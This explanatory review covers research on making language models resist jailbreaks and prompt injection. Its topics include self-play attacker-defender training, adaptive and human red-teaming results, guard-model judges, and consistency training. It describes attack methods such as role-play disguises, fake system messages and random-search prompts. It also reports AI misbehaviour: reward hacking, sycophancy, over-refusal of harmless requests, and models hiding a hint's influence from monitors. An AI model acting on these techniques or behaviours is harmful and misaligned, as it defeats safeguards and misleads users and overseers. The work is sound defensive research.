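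Wallace and colleagues also ranked one set of attacks by how often each worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This is a harder test than a random split, although the same attacker wrote both halves.

Training GPT-Red took a lot of computing power, roughly as much as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because a model trained to break other models would be useful to real attackers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected, but it gives less detail than Guo and colleagues do for GPT-5-Mini.

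### Jailbreak games in academic research

Most academic self-play for safety concerns jailbreaks, so it can't rely on checkers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites a request, either to disguise a harmful one or to make a harmless one look dangerous. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. A guard model, which classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe, determines who wins. The defender loses if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing.

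The researchers prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe response scores less. If the defender scored below 0 on some prompt, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better to refuse, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. But "safe" here means safe according to the guard model, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

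Two later projects use separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't also be a safe defender. They reward the attacker only for getting harmful requests answered or harmless ones refused, because an attacker rewarded whenever the defender does badly could win by making it write gibberish. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, first teach the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, then train the attacker and defender in turn.

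All three projects compared a learning attacker with a fixed alternative. The table shows results on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the undisguised requests for training.

| Project and model | Attack success: fixed / learning | Harmless requests answered: fixed / learning |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% / 8.5% | – / 94.4% |
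| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% / 19.8% | 91.6% / 96.8% |

The rows can't be compared with each other because each project used a different judge and a different fixed opponent. Liu and colleagues used a static set of attacks, while the other two projects froze the attacker. Compared with the fixed opponent, the learning attacker made the model safer in the first two projects. In the third, more attacks succeeded, but the model refused fewer harmless requests and kept its conversational quality, which fell sharply with the frozen attacker. The attacker in that project also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request, so a learning attacker may discourage excessive caution more effectively than a frozen one.

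Wen and colleagues also trained a model on plain harmful and harmless requests, without any attacker. This model resisted attacks as well as the one trained with a frozen attacker, but answered only 49.6% of the disguised harmless requests. Training with an attacker therefore helped mainly by showing the defender harmless requests in disguise.

The attacker also benefits from training against a defender that is still learning. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone because the model has to write the attacks as well as the answers.

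### When a model decides who won

Guo and colleagues suggest that self-play may need rewards a program can check, because otherwise both players could drift away from the real goal. The academic projects all use models as judges, so they give some idea of how serious this problem is. These judges are also a hidden source of labels, because guard models generally learn what is safe from labelled examples, even if people don't label the responses themselves.

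The type of judge can matter more than whether the attacker learns. Paulus and colleagues normally have a larger language model compare two responses and pick the better one. When this judge scored each response separately instead, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, a much larger change than freezing the attacker caused. The researchers suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit. The full method can still cause over-refusal. With it, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

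Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on the judge used in training. They replaced WildGuard, the original guard model, with Qwen3Guard, but kept WildGuard for the tests. The model trained with Qwen3Guard did better than the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. This is good evidence that the model had not simply learned WildGuard's quirks, although the two guard models could miss some of the same things.

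MAGIC's results are more concerning. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both as the training judge and in most of their tests. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, training cut the attack success rate on undisguised harmful requests in HarmBench from 25.0% to 1.9%. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two judges gave similar rates for the original model but very different rates for the trained one.

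Liu and colleagues' model, which was trained with WildGuard rather than Qwen3Guard, showed a similar gap in the same tests (4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o). The gap therefore may not mean that the defender learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard in particular. It could come from a standard that guard models share, or from some other difference between the two evaluations. In either case, the size of the improvement depends heavily on which model is the judge.

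### Preference pairs from current failures

A learning attacker can also supply data for preference training. Saha and colleagues tested an automated loop called Self-MOA on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The loop uses two helper models to write attacks. One expands a harmful request, and the other hides the request's intent. The loop keeps an attack if the model in training gives an answer that is both unsafe and useful. Once it has enough successful attacks, it retrains the helpers on them.

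The model answers each attack several times, and two automatic evaluators score the answers for safety and helpfulness. The loop pairs answers whose scores differ enough. After it collects about 1,000 pairs, a variant of DPO trains the model on them using both scores, with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness. The loop then searches for attacks that work on the new version. The models went through five to eight of these training stages.

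Over all stages, this used between one-eleventh and one-sixth as much data as the human-labelled set from Peking University. On attack prompts, the resulting models were 17% safer than models trained on that set, but 6.8% less helpful. Some of that loss is desirable, because the evaluator gives credit for useful answers to harmful requests. On harmless prompts, both kinds of training reduced helpfulness by almost the same amount, between 4% and 5%.

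The comparison counts training pairs but leaves out the labels behind the evaluators. A developer who already has good evaluators saves a lot of work, but one who has to build them for a new language or safety policy may still need many labels. Saha and colleagues warn against treating the evaluators as ground truth. They had people rate some responses, and these ratings favoured Self-MOA by a smaller margin, 7.9% for safety and 2.7% for helpfulness. They expect results may differ for models that keep their original safety training, which have fewer failures for the loop to find.

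## Do the gains hold against new attacks?

A model that resists the attacks in its training data may still fail on others, and tests vary in how far they depart from that data. The easiest tests use the same kind of attack with new requests. For example, a model trained on harmful requests disguised as role-play has to refuse different requests in the same disguise. Other tests use a kind of attack that was not in the training data, or move to another domain, as when a model trained on conflicts about formatting has to resist jailbreaks. In the most demanding tests, a program or a person adapts the attack to the trained model.

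| What is new | Results | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Han and colleagues: BCT and OPCT cut the success of static jailbreaks from 32–38% to 4% or less | The model has not just memorised the training requests |
| The kind of attack | Chua and colleagues: BCT cut the average effect of eight unfamiliar cues from 43 points to 27. Shen and colleagues: SIRL stopped about 99% or more of 20 kinds of static jailbreak | The defence covers more than the attacks in the training data |
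| The domain | Zheng and colleagues: jailbreak success on Qwen3-8B fell from 64% to 41%. Guo and colleagues: unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% | The model has learned something general about whose instructions to follow |
| The attacker, a program that adapts to the defended model | Han and colleagues: 10% of requests broken under BCT, under 1% under OPCT. Shah and colleagues: 0–33% of jailbreak requests and 37–96% of injection tasks lost under ACT. Shen and colleagues: SIRL stopped 71–100% | The defence holds against that attacker with that number of attempts |
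| The attacker, a skilled person | Guo and colleagues: success fell from 36.2% to 11.7% of tasks | The defence holds against strategies that people devise for themselves |

The test of Guo and colleagues' model was demanding in that the model had not faced these attackers before, but easy in that the tasks were of the kinds it had trained on.

### From formatting conflicts to jailbreaks

VerIH, Zheng and colleagues' dataset of harmless conflicts, contains no safety examples. To test whether training on it also improves safety, the researchers put a short safety policy in the system message, such as an instruction not to answer questions about dangerous topics. A jailbreak then becomes a conflict between the user and the system message. They also kept the reminder used in training that the system message takes precedence.

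The table gives attack success rates for the original model, the original model with the policy and reminder, and the trained model with both. The TensorTrust attacks are attempts to break the rules of a password game.

| Model | WildJailbreak: original / with policy / trained | TensorTrust: original / with policy / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% / 73.3% / 54.7% | 59.5% / 54.8% / 46.8% |
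| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% / 64.1% / 41.3% | 55.9% / 49.1% / 32.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6% / 49.6% / 31.8% | 51.3% / 50.3% / 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 29.7% / 38.2% / 24.0% | 12.5% / 11.8% / 6.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 90.7% / 88.1% / 71.1% | 38.7% / 39.5% / 57.9% |

With the policy in place, training cut the jailbreak success rate by 17 to 23 points on the four smaller models. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts they answered fell by at most 2.4 points, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. The gain was smaller on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the newest and largest model. It resisted jailbreaks better without the policy than with it, and training improved on its best earlier result by only 5.7 points.

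Only part of the improvement came from training. On Qwen3-8B, adding the policy and reminder helped about as much as the training that followed. The conflicts in the training data also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of pairs without conflicts, 58% of jailbreaks still worked, compared with 41% after training on the full dataset.

On Phi-4-mini-reasoning, training made the TensorTrust attacks more successful. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The model handled 33% of the game's legitimate requests correctly before training and 72% after. A model that often fails to give legitimate users the right response will often fail to give it to attackers too, so this failure accounted for part of the model's earlier resistance.

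Training on a stronger model's answers also transfers to new attacks. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way with LoRA, 31.2% of the TensorTrust attacks worked, about the same as with checkers. Random rewards made the model more vulnerable than it had been before training. The dataset that Huang and colleagues built also improved results on safety tests, so the transfer does not seem limited to VerIH.

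Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on a set of more realistic conflicts, which OpenAI built to test compliance with its Model Spec. The model complied in 74.3% of cases on its own, 86.6% with OpenAI's usage policy and the reminder in its prompt, and 89.7% after training. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking scored 89.0%. The two models are still unlikely to be equally robust, because these are practical conflicts, not attacks designed to defeat a particular model.

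The WildJailbreak attacks were all static, and between 24% and 71% of them still worked after training. Zheng and colleagues list automated attacks among the tests still needed.

### What IH-Challenge changed beyond its own tasks

Guo and colleagues measured transfer more widely, using 16 tests that cover both tasks like those in training and quite different ones. The gains averaged 10 points but varied a lot.

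| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations where the user contradicts the system message | 84% | 95% |
| Conversations where the user contradicts the developer | 83% | 95% |
| Conversations where the developer contradicts the system message | 86% | 86% |
| Maths tutor that must not give the answer (rule in the system message) | 96% | 99% |
| TensorTrust (rule in the developer message) | 76% | 91% |
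| OpenAI's internal prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, which includes prompt injections | 88% | 91% |

The training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between the system message and the developer. The model still broke the higher-ranking rule in about one case in seven, which matters to a company that puts its safety rules in the system message and lets outside developers build on its model. The lack of improvement is surprising because performance on the other two kinds of conflict in these conversations rose by 11 or 12 points. The model may have mostly learned to treat messages from users, the usual source of attacks, with caution rather than to compare ranks in general.

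The model's score on OpenAI's internal prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%, which is impressive. But the attacks are static, and a perfect score can't show how close the model is to failing. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, the model gained only 3 points.

For the safety test, Guo and colleagues used difficult conversations on topics such as harassment and personal data, and put a policy for each topic in the system message. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. With the policy, the trained model was safer on every topic than the original model with or without it, and remained about as helpful. Guo and colleagues argue that a harmful request conflicts with the policy, so a model that is better at resolving conflicts is also better at recognising when to refuse. The method doesn't need labels for individual responses but, as with VerIH, someone still has to write the policy and judge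 what counts as harmful.

### Telling who is speaking

A model has to know an instruction's rank before it can apply the hierarchy. Chat software marks each message with its role, but a model might judge the role partly by style. System messages tend to be formal and commanding, so the model could learn to treat any text in that style as authoritative, even text on a web page. An attacker could then gain authority by imitating the style, and training against some imitations might not protect the model against others.

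Some evidence bears on whether an instruction's style matters. One of Guo and colleagues' held-out attacks puts a fake system message inside a lower-ranking one, and their training substantially improved resistance to it. Shah and colleagues struggled to get an earlier project's nonsensical attack strings to work on their models, but handwritten plain-language injections, many of which imitated official messages, worked 82% to 88% of the time. This result is consistent with style mattering, but plain language could also work better for other reasons. A cleaner test would keep an instruction's role marker fixed and vary only the style.

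### Low static rates, high adaptive ones

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues warned in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences which stop static attacks often fail against attackers who can adapt to them. Shah and colleagues saw this with prompt injection. After BCT, static injections worked on Qwen3-8B at most 4% of the time on each of three test sets, but an attacker trained against the same model succeeded on 94.4% of tasks.

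The attacker was a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It wrote text to add to the end of a document so that the defended model would begin its reply with a particular word. Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker with GRPO for each combination of model and defence. They then gave each attacker eight attempts at each of 108 new tasks and counted the defence as having failed on a task if any attempt worked.

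Part of the increase comes from this way of counting. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

On the static set with the same kind of task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against BCT-trained Qwen3-8B. At that rate, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed on about 18% of tasks. The attacker succeeded on far more, so it must have learned to write more effective attacks.

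The next table gives results for all five models, including those from a similar experiment on jailbreaks.

| Model | Injection tasks lost: none / ACT / BCT | Jailbreak requests lost: none / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% / 63.0% / 80.6% | 100% / 14% / 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% / 59.3% / 94.4% | 100% / 0% / 30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% / 96.3% / 98.1% | 88% / 33% / 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% / 49.5% / 42.6% | 97% / 0% / 15% |
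| gpt-oss-20b | 100% / 37.0% / 57.4% | 94% / 1% / 1% |

ACT protected against adaptive injections better than BCT on four of the five models, but neither method helped much on Gemma-4-E4B, even though both had cut the success rate of static injections on that model to about 7% or less. The same model held up better against jailbreaks, so Shah and colleagues think better training settings might have helped, though perhaps these would have made the model somewhat less useful.

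On gpt-oss-20b, BCT did better than ACT on all three static sets, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 57.4% of tasks against the model trained with BCT and 37.0% against the one trained with ACT. A developer who compared the methods only on static attacks would have chosen the one more vulnerable to the adaptive attacker.

ACT's lower attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b didn't always mean that users got their tasks done. Shah and colleagues also counted the tasks with a good outcome, meaning that in at least one of the eight attempts the attack failed and the model completed the user's task. ACT had good outcomes on 39.8% of tasks, the same as with no defence, compared with 68.5% for BCT. Since the attacker succeeded on 37.0% of tasks under ACT, the model must have neither obeyed the attacker nor completed the user's task in any attempt on at least 23% of tasks. The results were reversed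 on Phi-4-reasoning, where BCT had a slightly lower attack success rate but good outcomes on 22.2% of tasks, compared with 47.2% for ACT.

These tests are also narrow, because the attacker had a single goal and the model had no tools. A real injection might try to make an agent send an email or change a file.

### Adaptive jailbreaks

ACT's advantage was clearer for jailbreaks. The attacker never succeeded against ACT on Qwen3-8B or Phi-4-reasoning, and succeeded on only 1% of requests on gpt-oss-20b. This fits the finding that ACT-trained models kept refusing after the researchers replaced their reasoning, which suggests that an attacker gains little by misdirecting the reasoning.

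Here the attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model that practised on 15 harmful requests and then attacked 85 others. It sometimes succeeded much more often on the requests it had practised on. Against BCT-trained Phi-4-reasoning, it succeeded on 67% of those 15 and 6% of the rest. The gap is uncertain because 15 requests is a small sample. But someone who wants help with a particular crime can practise on that request, so the rate on unpractised requests may understate the danger. With ACT, none of the 15 practised requests worked on any model except Gemma-4-E4B.

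Han and colleagues used a very similar attacker to compare BCT with OPCT, which scores the model's own attempts. With no defence in place, the attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of 83 requests it had not practised on.

| Model | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.0% |

BCT was a fairly good defence in this experiment, and OPCT was a better one, but the paper reports BCT's results inconsistently. According to the abstract, BCT stopped 87% of the attacks on average, but according to the introduction, the attacker broke 87% of the requests. The results table shows that 87% is a defence rate, as in the abstract, though slightly too low. BCT's average attack success rate in the table is 9.6%, so it stopped about 90% of attacks. The paper's discussion of these results gives different attack success rates, about 12% and 4% on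 the two Qwen models, but these are also low.

OPCT's lead comes from the two Qwen models. On gpt-oss-20b the methods all scored zero, but BCT's score means little because BCT training had almost destroyed that model's abilities.

### Confidence rewards under random search

Shen and colleagues tested SIRL, which rewards confident responses, against three attacks that adapt to the defended model. One uses the model's gradients to choose the text of the attack. SIRL stopped all of these attacks on the two Llama models and 94% to 97% on the two Qwen models. Another uses a language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and SIRL stopped 89% to 100% of these attacks.

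The third attack, random search, makes small random changes to a prompt and keeps the ones that bring the model closer to complying. SIRL again stopped every attempt on the Llama models, but only 71% to 89% on the Qwen models. When Shen and colleagues used random-search attacks prepared in advance on a different model, SIRL-trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped more than 90% of them. They claim in the abstract a defence rate of at least 89% against attacks "from static prompts to adaptive attacks", but the random-search results on Qwen fall short of this.

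SIRL still did well compared with the alternatives. SFT on labelled answers stopped only 46% to 70% of the adaptive attacks. DPO came close to SIRL on the gradient attack, stopping 90% to 100%. SIRL may be vulnerable to random search because it makes a few stock openings highly probable. If the model's safety depends on those openings, an attacker only has to find text that makes some other opening more probable. Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

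### How hard did the attackers try?

Results against adaptive attackers are less informative when the attackers are weak, and most of these attackers were trained with little compute. Han and colleagues trained nine of them in about 45 hours on a single GPU, or five hours each. A method that withstands such attackers may still fail against one like GPT-Red, which took far more compute to train.

Shah and colleagues decided how much to train their injection attackers by looking at when attackers stopped improving against undefended models. This gives every defence the same test, but defended models are harder to break, so attackers might need more training to reach their best results against them. The attackers' true success rates could therefore be higher than those in the table.

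The defence rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the jailbreak tests, the attacker had up to 40 attempts at each request, in eight sessions of up to five. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 40 attempts would succeed 33% of the time and 500 attempts more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will usually refuse a similar one. Even so, a defence rate measured over 40 attempts shouldn't be applied to an attacker who can make thousands.

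The jailbreak attackers also started from the kind of attack the models had been trained on. Han and colleagues used only jailbreaks that rely on role-play and invented scenarios, both to train their models and as the attacker's starting examples. The attacker could move away from those examples during training, but nothing pushed it towards other methods, such as requests in code or another language. Shah and colleagues used the same kind of jailbreak, and note that they did not test attackers with access to the model's gradients. These experiments show that the defences hold up when an attacker gets better at a known approach, but they offer less evidence about attackers that use a different one.

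### Small tests and fallible judges

Even if an attack succeeds on none of 83 requests, its true success rate could be as high as 4.4%, by Han and colleagues' own calculation. OPCT's 1.2% on Qwen3-8B is one request out of 83. The differences between BCT and OPCT on the Qwen models are too large to be chance, but 83 requests are too few to tell whether OPCT's true failure rate is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000, a difference that would matter greatly for a service with millions of users.

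The choice of judge can matter even more. Two of the experiments above applied BCT to Qwen3-8B and attacked it with a 7-billion-parameter model that practised on 15 requests and had 40 attempts at each new one. The attacker succeeded on 12% of requests in Han and colleagues' experiment and 30% in Shah and colleagues'.

One likely reason for the gap is that the two projects used different thresholds for a successful attack. Both used StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal 0 and a harmful answer up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing it is. Han and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite do the scoring and counted an attack as successful from 0.75, while Shah and colleagues used a smaller model trained for the purpose and counted from 0.5. An answer that scores 0.6 is therefore a successful attack only under Shah and colleagues' threshold. Only Shah and colleagues also mixed ordinary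 requests into the training to keep the model useful, which may have weakened the defence. The static attack success rates differed in the same direction (4% and 18%), so the gap does not come only from the attackers.

In both projects, the judge that decided the final result also supplied the attacker's reward during training. The attacker may have learned to produce answers that the judge overrates, which would make the defences look worse than they are. This problem affects all the defences in a comparison, so the ranking of methods within one paper is more reliable than any single percentage. The injection tests avoid this problem because a program can check whether a reply begins with a certain word.

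### People with a reason to succeed

Guo and colleagues also had people attack their model. They recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from high school diplomas to doctorates. Each worker attacked up to ten combinations of a model and a type of task from IH-Challenge, and could refine an attack as often as they liked. Those who succeeded on a combination split a prize of $30 for every worker assigned to it, usually $510 because most combinations had 17 workers. Fewer winners meant larger shares, which gave people a reason to persist with the hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

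| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The defence rate rose from 63.8% to about 88%, even though people made over 50% more attempts against the trained model. Success per attempt, which is a better measure of how much harder the model became to break, fell to roughly a quarter of its previous level. This is among the strongest results for any method that trains without gold labels, because the attackers were motivated, adapted to the model and didn't attack in the same ways as an automated attacker.

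The tasks came from the same 19 types as the training data, so the experiment shows only that the model resists new strategies on familiar tasks. The model might do worse in an unfamiliar setting. The workers were also ordinary people with varied expertise. Professional attackers, who know which methods have worked on other models, might have had more success.

OpenAI reports that the gains from IH-Challenge generalise to held-out and adversarial tests of the instruction hierarchy. The results with people support this, but they don't mean the model will stay hard to break. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen copy of the model. They started from a GPT-5 model without safety guardrails and rewarded it whenever a checker found a violation. Its success rate started low and kept rising during training. Attackers have the same opportunity when a model stays fixed after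 release.

The monitor in the last row of the table is a second copy of the trained model that reads each response and blocks those that break the hierarchy. The further drop from 11.7% to 7.1% could be chance, but the monitor also greatly slowed the trained attacker's progress. Judging by Guo and colleagues' static tests alone, the monitor would have seemed not worth adding, because in those tests safeguards of this kind reduced the trained model's ability more than they improved its robustness, and some made it less robust.

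## What if the model's own behaviour is wrong to begin with?

Every method that learns from the model itself assumes the model already gets something right. In consistency training, this is its answer to the clean prompt. With a confidence reward, it is the model's most confident response, which can be a needless refusal. In self-grading, it is the model's verdicts, which can become lenient. The assumption is easiest to examine in consistency training, because the target is a response that anyone can read.

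### A wrong answer in every phrasing

Suppose a user asks which is heavier, a litre of water or a litre of cooking oil. The right answer is water, but the model thinks it is oil. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) would then have this effect:

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Oil | Oil |
| With "My brother says it's the oil." | Oil | Oil |
| With "I think it's the water." | Water | Oil |
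| With "Bear in mind that oil floats on water." | Water | Oil |

The model now gives the same wrong answer to every prompt. The added text in the last prompt was a good reason to change the answer, but training taught the model to ignore it. The same can happen with safety. If a model gives harmful help when asked directly but refuses a role-play version of the request, BCT trains it to help with both.

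Wrong targets can be very common. When Gupta and colleagues collected clean answers for BCT, only 45% of Gemma's and 53% of Llama's were correct. Training on them barely lowered accuracy on questions without hints, since the models were mostly learning to repeat what they already said. Accuracy fell mainly when a hint was right. The target contradicted the hint on 144 of the 239 training questions with a correct hint for Gemma, and on 114 for Llama.

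### What a filter has to know

Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in their jailbreak data in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This filter guards against unsafe targets.

Such a filter has to recognise refusals, which is fairly easy, but it works only if refusing is the right response. Here it was, because the clean prompts came from a public set of harmful requests. On everyday requests, the same filter could let mistaken refusals through. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, but explains it when the question is part of a story. This pair passes the filter, and BCT would then teach the model to refuse both versions.

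The filter therefore reintroduces a judgement about what is safe, although one judgement can cover a whole collection of prompts. Irpan and colleagues list human-designed filters among the inputs their method still needs.

Wrong answers to factual questions are harder to filter out, because doing so requires knowing the right ones. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT that used an answer key to keep the model's correct answers, replace wrong answers when the hint was correct, and drop the remaining questions. Even then, the training reduced the influence of correct hints on Gemma slightly more than it reduced the influence of wrong ones.

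### Training models that already have a fault

Africa and Mani tested what happens when the starting behaviour is bad. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 models with known faults. There were four kinds of fault:

- Sycophancy. The models learned from about 20 maths problems in which a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They then confirmed wrong answers too.
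- Reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow fault, in this case risky financial advice.
- A false shortcut, which was to treat any restaurant review that mentions ambience as favourable.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. These included BCT, activation consistency training (ACT), and methods in which the model writes several answers and trains on the one it is most confident in, or revises a draft and trains on the revision. For comparison, they also trained models on a single answer per prompt, without selection or revision.

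The table shows the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Training | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate before | 78% | 76% | 18% |
| ACT | +18.8 | −55.2 | −17.2 |
| BCT | +10.0 | −48.5 | −17.5 |
| Most confident of three answers | +4.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Revised draft | +7.8 | −11.6 | −5.3 |
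| Single answer, no selection | −0.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy usually became more entrenched, while reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually declined. The false shortcut showed no overall trend. Across all seven methods, only 43 of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. The evidence that training entrenched sycophancy is strong for ACT, which reduced it in 2 of 20 runs, but BCT's 7 of 20 could be chance.

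Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and disrupts erratic ones. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is still hard to predict. In a smaller experiment on two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Larger models may hack more coherently, making the habit stable enough to reinforce.

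There is also reason to be cautious about the large effects of ACT and BCT, because the training may have badly damaged the models. One table gives average MMLU scores of 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, and guessing would score about 25%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be worse at reward hacking, and more inclined to agree with a user than to work out the answer. The same table gives about 52% for the methods that write new answers, but a breakdown of those runs by starting model implies an average of about 33%, so the paper's ability scores are hard to rely on.

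Consistency training also seems to have made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful answers, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The main text describes the scale correctly, but one passage in the appendix wrongly describes the increase as an improvement in safety.

### Does choosing among answers make a fault worse?

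Africa and Mani prove a simple result about methods that sample k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. Then

probability that the chosen answer is faulty = average of η(highest of the k scores)

If η rises with the score, choosing the best-scoring answer makes the fault at least as common as before, and a larger k can make it even more common. Selection makes the fault less common when η falls with the score.

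For example, suppose that 60% of the answers in the top half of scores are sycophantic, and 40% of those in the bottom half. A random answer is then sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers is in the top half unless all three are in the bottom half, so it is in the top half 87.5% of the time. It is therefore sycophantic 0.875 × 60% + 0.125 × 40% = 57.5% of the time.

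In the experiments, however, η was nearly flat in most cases, so selection should have made little difference. For reward hacking, training on a single answer without selection often worked about as well as training on one chosen from several. So most of the change seems to come from training on the model's own text, whichever answer the method picks.

Sycophancy may be an exception. Training on single answers hardly changed it, while most methods that select or revise answers increased it. But in direct comparisons with single-answer training, the difference was statistically significant for only one method. Even when a separate reward model chose the answers, sycophancy increased in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average.

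### Which models escaped?

The starting model mattered more than the selection method. Under the methods that write new answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault. On the instruction-tuned version, it fell by 0.2 points. Africa and Mani credit reinforcement learning from human feedback for the difference, but instruction tuning also includes supervised fine-tuning, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

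*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models with published copies from each stage of training. It found that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and SFT, although preference training is usually blamed. A developer who applies consistency training to an early version of a model may therefore copy sycophancy that is already there, which is a reason to check the earlier stages too.

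Africa and Mani reconcile their results with those of Irpan and colleagues in a similar way. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose clean answers were mostly not sycophantic, whereas the clean answers of the deliberately flawed models often contained the fault. This explanation is incomplete, because Africa and Mani's example of a clean sycophancy prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The habit of praise may still have carried over into those answers.

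### Influence that the model no longer mentions

Even when the clean answer is right, training a model to copy all of it can hide a remaining fault. BCT teaches the model not to mention hints, so if a hint still sways it, the model may write an ordinary-looking argument for the hinted answer. A monitor would then see the mistake but not that the hint caused it.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, introduced rate matching to avoid this. For each question, the model writes many responses with the hint and many without it. Each response to the hinted prompt then gets

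reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent. T is 1 if this response gives the hinted answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model picks B in 40% of its responses when the user suggests B, and in 5% when nobody does. A response that picks B gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14, so RL makes B less likely. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero. A response that discusses the user's suggestion and rejects it gets the same reward as one that never mentions it.

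Rate matching trains the model to match its behaviour on the clean prompt, even if that behaviour is wrong. If the model wrongly picks B 70% of the time without a hint, then 70% is the target. The method can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling several versions of a prompt towards their average rate. This could help when nobody can remove the misleading feature from the text.

### How well does rate matching work?

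Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The training hints were arguments for a wrong answer. They tested the models with this kind of hint and five others, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions.

BCT reduced the influence of the kind of hint used in training more than rate matching did. For the other kinds, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching reduced the average influence on gpt-oss-20b. BCT failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

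The researchers then measured how often the model's response mentioned the hint when the model had switched to the hinted answer. BCT made both models mention the hint substantially less often, for the trained kind and on average across the untrained kinds. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce mentions for any of the five untrained kinds, and on gpt-oss-20b it increased their average. It did make gpt-oss-20b less likely to mention the trained kind, so it doesn't fully prevent concealment.

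Some of BCT's apparent concealment could be an artefact. The researchers compared one response with the hint to one without it, and on questions this hard, a model often changes its answer by chance. When that happens, the model has no influence to admit. If BCT removes many of the switches caused by the hint, a larger share of the remaining switches will be accidental. But this can't easily explain the results on gpt-oss-20b, which mentioned the untrained hints less after BCT even though BCT did not reduce their average influence.

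The measure of whether a model mentions the hint is also lenient. It counts any text that would make no sense without the hint, including oblique references that a monitor might miss. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't guarantee open reasoning either, since a model that learns to give safe-looking answers may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning.

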